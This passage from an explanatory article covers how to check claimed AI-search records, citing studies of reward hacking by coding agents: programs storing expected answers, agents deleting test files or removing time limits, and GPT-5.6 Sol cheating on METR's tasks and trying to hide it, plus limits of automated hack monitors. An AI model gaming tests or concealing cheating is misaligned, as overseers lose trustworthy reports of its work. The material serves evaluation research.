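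Scoring the old record on both sets helps separate these causes. Suppose a new program scores 90 on the visible tests and 80 on the held-out ones, and the old record scores 85 and 76. The old record did not come from the search and still has a 9-point gap, so most of the new program's 10-point gap probably comes from the held-out tests being harder. The new program beats the old record by 5 points on the visible tests and 4 on the held-out ones.

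If researchers use the held-out score to decide when to stop or which run to publish, they select for luck on that set too. They then need a third set, which nobody has used, to test the final claim.

### Held-out tests compared with human judgement

When a gap looks suspicious, an evaluator may want to know whether the program games the tests or is a genuine attempt that failed. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to tell. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a solution template, the visible tests and the script that runs them, and it could edit every file. The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents, then reviewed by hand the programs that any of the automatic methods had flagged.

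Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. The reviewers classified seven as reward hacking, mostly programs with stored answers, and three as heuristics that solved only part of the problem. The other four were honest attempts, but three were too slow and one missed a special case.

The held-out tests also flagged only about half of the hacks the reviewers confirmed. Some hacked programs stored so few answers that they failed even the visible tests, and a few passed everything. Three heuristic programs by Claude Code also passed every test, because the held-out tests were a random sample from the same weak set. One typical heuristic solved the problem properly for sizes up to 3 and, for anything larger, printed 0, which was usually the expected answer.

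File-edit detection flagged six cases, all from Gemini CLI. In five, the agent had deleted the test files after passing, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had changed the test script and removed the time limit, but its program was correct under the original script. None of the six edits helped a wrong program pass. The method also can't detect stored answers, because they require no edit to the tests.

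A language model, GPT-5, was the best detector of hacks. It read the problem and the final program for 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code, about a dozen of which were hacks. On the problems with sound tests, it raised one false alarm and missed no known hack. On nine problems with faulty tests, it raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. One of these nine had many correct answers, but for one input the test accepted only the pair (20250126, 1), so an agent could hardly pass without storing that number in its program. Codex stored answers on four of the nine faulty problems, where the verifier's false negatives had made cheating the only practical way to pass, and on one of the other 145.

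The count of missed hacks may be too low. The reviewers spot-checked some of the programs no method had flagged and assumed the rest were legitimate, so they would probably have missed a hack that no method caught.

Held-out tests are more useful for checking a record than this comparison suggests. On the problems with sound tests, no program with stored answers passed both the visible and held-out tests. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether the agent cheated, because a wrong program hasn't set a record either way. But held-out tests should differ in kind from the visible ones, with larger inputs and rarer cases, so that they don't share the same gaps.

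### The limits of reading transcripts

A transcript of an agent's actions and reasoning can reveal things that the final program doesn't. Gemini's transcripts, for example, showed that in one case, before it wrote any code, it had planned to delete the test files. But a transcript shows no sign of cheating when a false improvement comes from an honest mistake or from a fault in the verifier that the agent never noticed.

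Automatic reviewers also become less reliable on harder material. Gabor and colleagues cite a study in which language-model judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench's large code repositories than on contest problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a detector for hacks by coding agents. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both misses and false alarms. The score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when the detector compared ten transcripts at once, but scores stayed between 0 and 0.4 for hacks that depend on the meaning of the code.

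When hacking is rare, most alarms can be false. METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs of GPT-5, according to Gabor and colleagues. Its automatic monitor missed 16.7% of hacks and flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, it would catch 15 hacks and raise about 35 false alarms, so people still have to read the flagged runs.

Reading every rollout is impractical in a large search. At the average length that Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume, the 25,600 rollouts of a TTT-Discover run contain about 400 million tokens. A reviewer can start with the winner and its ancestors, which are usually few. In the 100-step searches that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, the median depth of the chain from the starting program to the winner was six on mathematical problems and four on contest problems. But when the search also trains the model, false rewards given to rollouts outside that chain may also have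 shaped the winner.

### Three time horizons for one model

Once reviewers have identified suspect runs, they still have to decide how to score them. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, and the result depended heavily on how it treated those runs. R&D World gives the three values:

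| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It cheats on four, solves three of the others and fails the remaining three. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs and 70% if the evaluator counts cheating as success. The scoring rule therefore determines whether these tasks lie beyond the model's 50% horizon, exactly on it or within it.

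Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task within the rules, but may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures the model's ability to get a passing score by any means. Discarding the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard. Discarding runs also removes scarce data, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that METR would have lost results from some of its most informative tasks.

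METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The largest is far above the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and the confidence interval around the middle one is too wide to be useful. Even 11.3 hours isn't a firm lower limit, because any cheating that METR missed would have counted as success. The model had also tried to hide its cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A report that gave only one of these numbers, without the rule used to calculate it, would be misleading even if every run had been recorded correctly.

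### A valid record and a claim about the method

A certificate can prove that a new construction beats the old one, but it can't show why the search found it. The cause may be a new algorithm, a better prompt, a larger budget or a person who restated the problem. Gideoni and colleagues tested some of these explanations on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per method and problem.

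They compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple baselines. The first is independent sampling, as in their scaffold experiment. The second works in rounds and shows the model three working programs chosen at random from the previous round, regardless of score. The first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so a second run could have changed some of these results. For the kissing number in 11 dimensions, both baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. All three fell far below AlphaEvolve's 593, which probably took a larger budget and more expert knowledge.

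The formulation of a problem could matter more than the search method. One of the nine problems is an inequality about a function and its Fourier transform, where a lower value is better. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines improved the published value from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by searching the same family of functions, built from four polynomials with adjustable weights. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical trouble. With this change, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement roughly 20 times as large as the one from search alone. Researchers who tested only their own system on the new formulation could have reported a valid record and wrongly credited the system with it.

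Prompts can have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles gives the best known sum and suggests where to put large and small circles and which optimisation software to use. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Six runs are weak evidence, because even if the prompt made no difference, the four successes would include all three standard-prompt runs one time in five.

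Gideoni and colleagues recommend giving all methods the same prompt, but a shared prompt may still favor one method. Switching from the minimal prompt to ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt lowered the two baselines' scores from 2.632 to 2.626 and from 2.636 to 2.621. The expert prompt's hints were probably written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. Comparing the methods with both prompts would show whether one method's lead depends on the wording.

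Pelleriti and colleagues asked whether late progress in a search comes from new ideas or from adjusting numbers. They took programs from the middle of searches on mathematical problems and tuned only the numerical constants with a standard optimiser, using 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole search. The search had still found the structure of those programs, but we would need other evidence to claim that it kept inventing better algorithms until the end.

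They also reran the prompts behind 36 improvements, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. One successful run therefore doesn't show how reliably a method finds its best result.

### Equal budgets and outside review

Researchers can measure what a method adds by giving a simpler method the same model and number of attempts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this for TTT-Discover on problems besides the GPU kernel task, giving independent sampling and OpenEvolve 25,600 attempts each. The table shows four of the results. The last problem in the table is to remove measurement noise from data on gene activity in single cells.

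| Problem | Better | Best earlier result | Independent sampling | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| Single-cell data (one test set) | Higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

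On the minimum overlap problem, independent sampling alone beat AlphaEvolve's record by 0.000018. TTT-Discover beat the record by 0.000048, so its reuse of earlier solutions and its training account for at most the remaining 0.000030. On the first autocorrelation inequality, sampling didn't even match the best human result of 1.50973, so reuse and training seem to have been essential there.

The comparison with OpenEvolve is less fair than the equal number of attempts makes it look. OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many attempts ran out of space before the model had finished its answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge this and left the prompts unchanged to stay faithful to the original system. Updating the model also takes extra computing, so an equal number of attempts doesn't mean an equal amount of computing.

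They also asked outsiders to review the results and printed the reviews in full. Davide Torlo, a mathematician, confirmed that the step functions improve the two records and explained how to check them, although he doesn't say in his review whether he wrote his own program. The organisers of the GPU competition explained why the winning kernel was fast. They accepted its use of 16-bit numbers under the competition's tolerance but warned that this could cause numerical problems in full workloads. Eric Sun, who reviewed the single-cell results, found real gains on the benchmark's metrics but cautioned that these may not lead to new biological insight.

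The reviewers doubted whether a high score is useful, and rerunning the verifier could not settle that. None of them tested whether TTT-Discover's training caused the gains, so their reviews don't replace the equal-budget comparison.

Reviewers may also depend on the developer for access. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol used the model's raw reasoning and other sensitive information, and in return OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR still published an unflattering result, but readers can't know whether the approval changed the rest of the post. A certificate that anyone can download avoids this problem.

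### What a report should publish

Gideoni and colleagues ask researchers to disclose the search setup and the expert knowledge in prompts and starting programs. Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting the verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. For a claimed record, outsiders need at least the following:

- the certificate, with every number at full precision, or the complete source code of a program;
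- the exact version and settings of the verifier, so that others can reproduce its verdict and look for faults;
- the tolerance for each constraint, along with the largest violation in the winning candidate;
- the reference value, its source and the date on which somebody last checked that it was current;
- the number of attempts across all runs, including failed and abandoned ones, and the rule for scoring suspect runs;
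- the rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them, so that others can score them again with a corrected verifier and recover any real improvement it missed.
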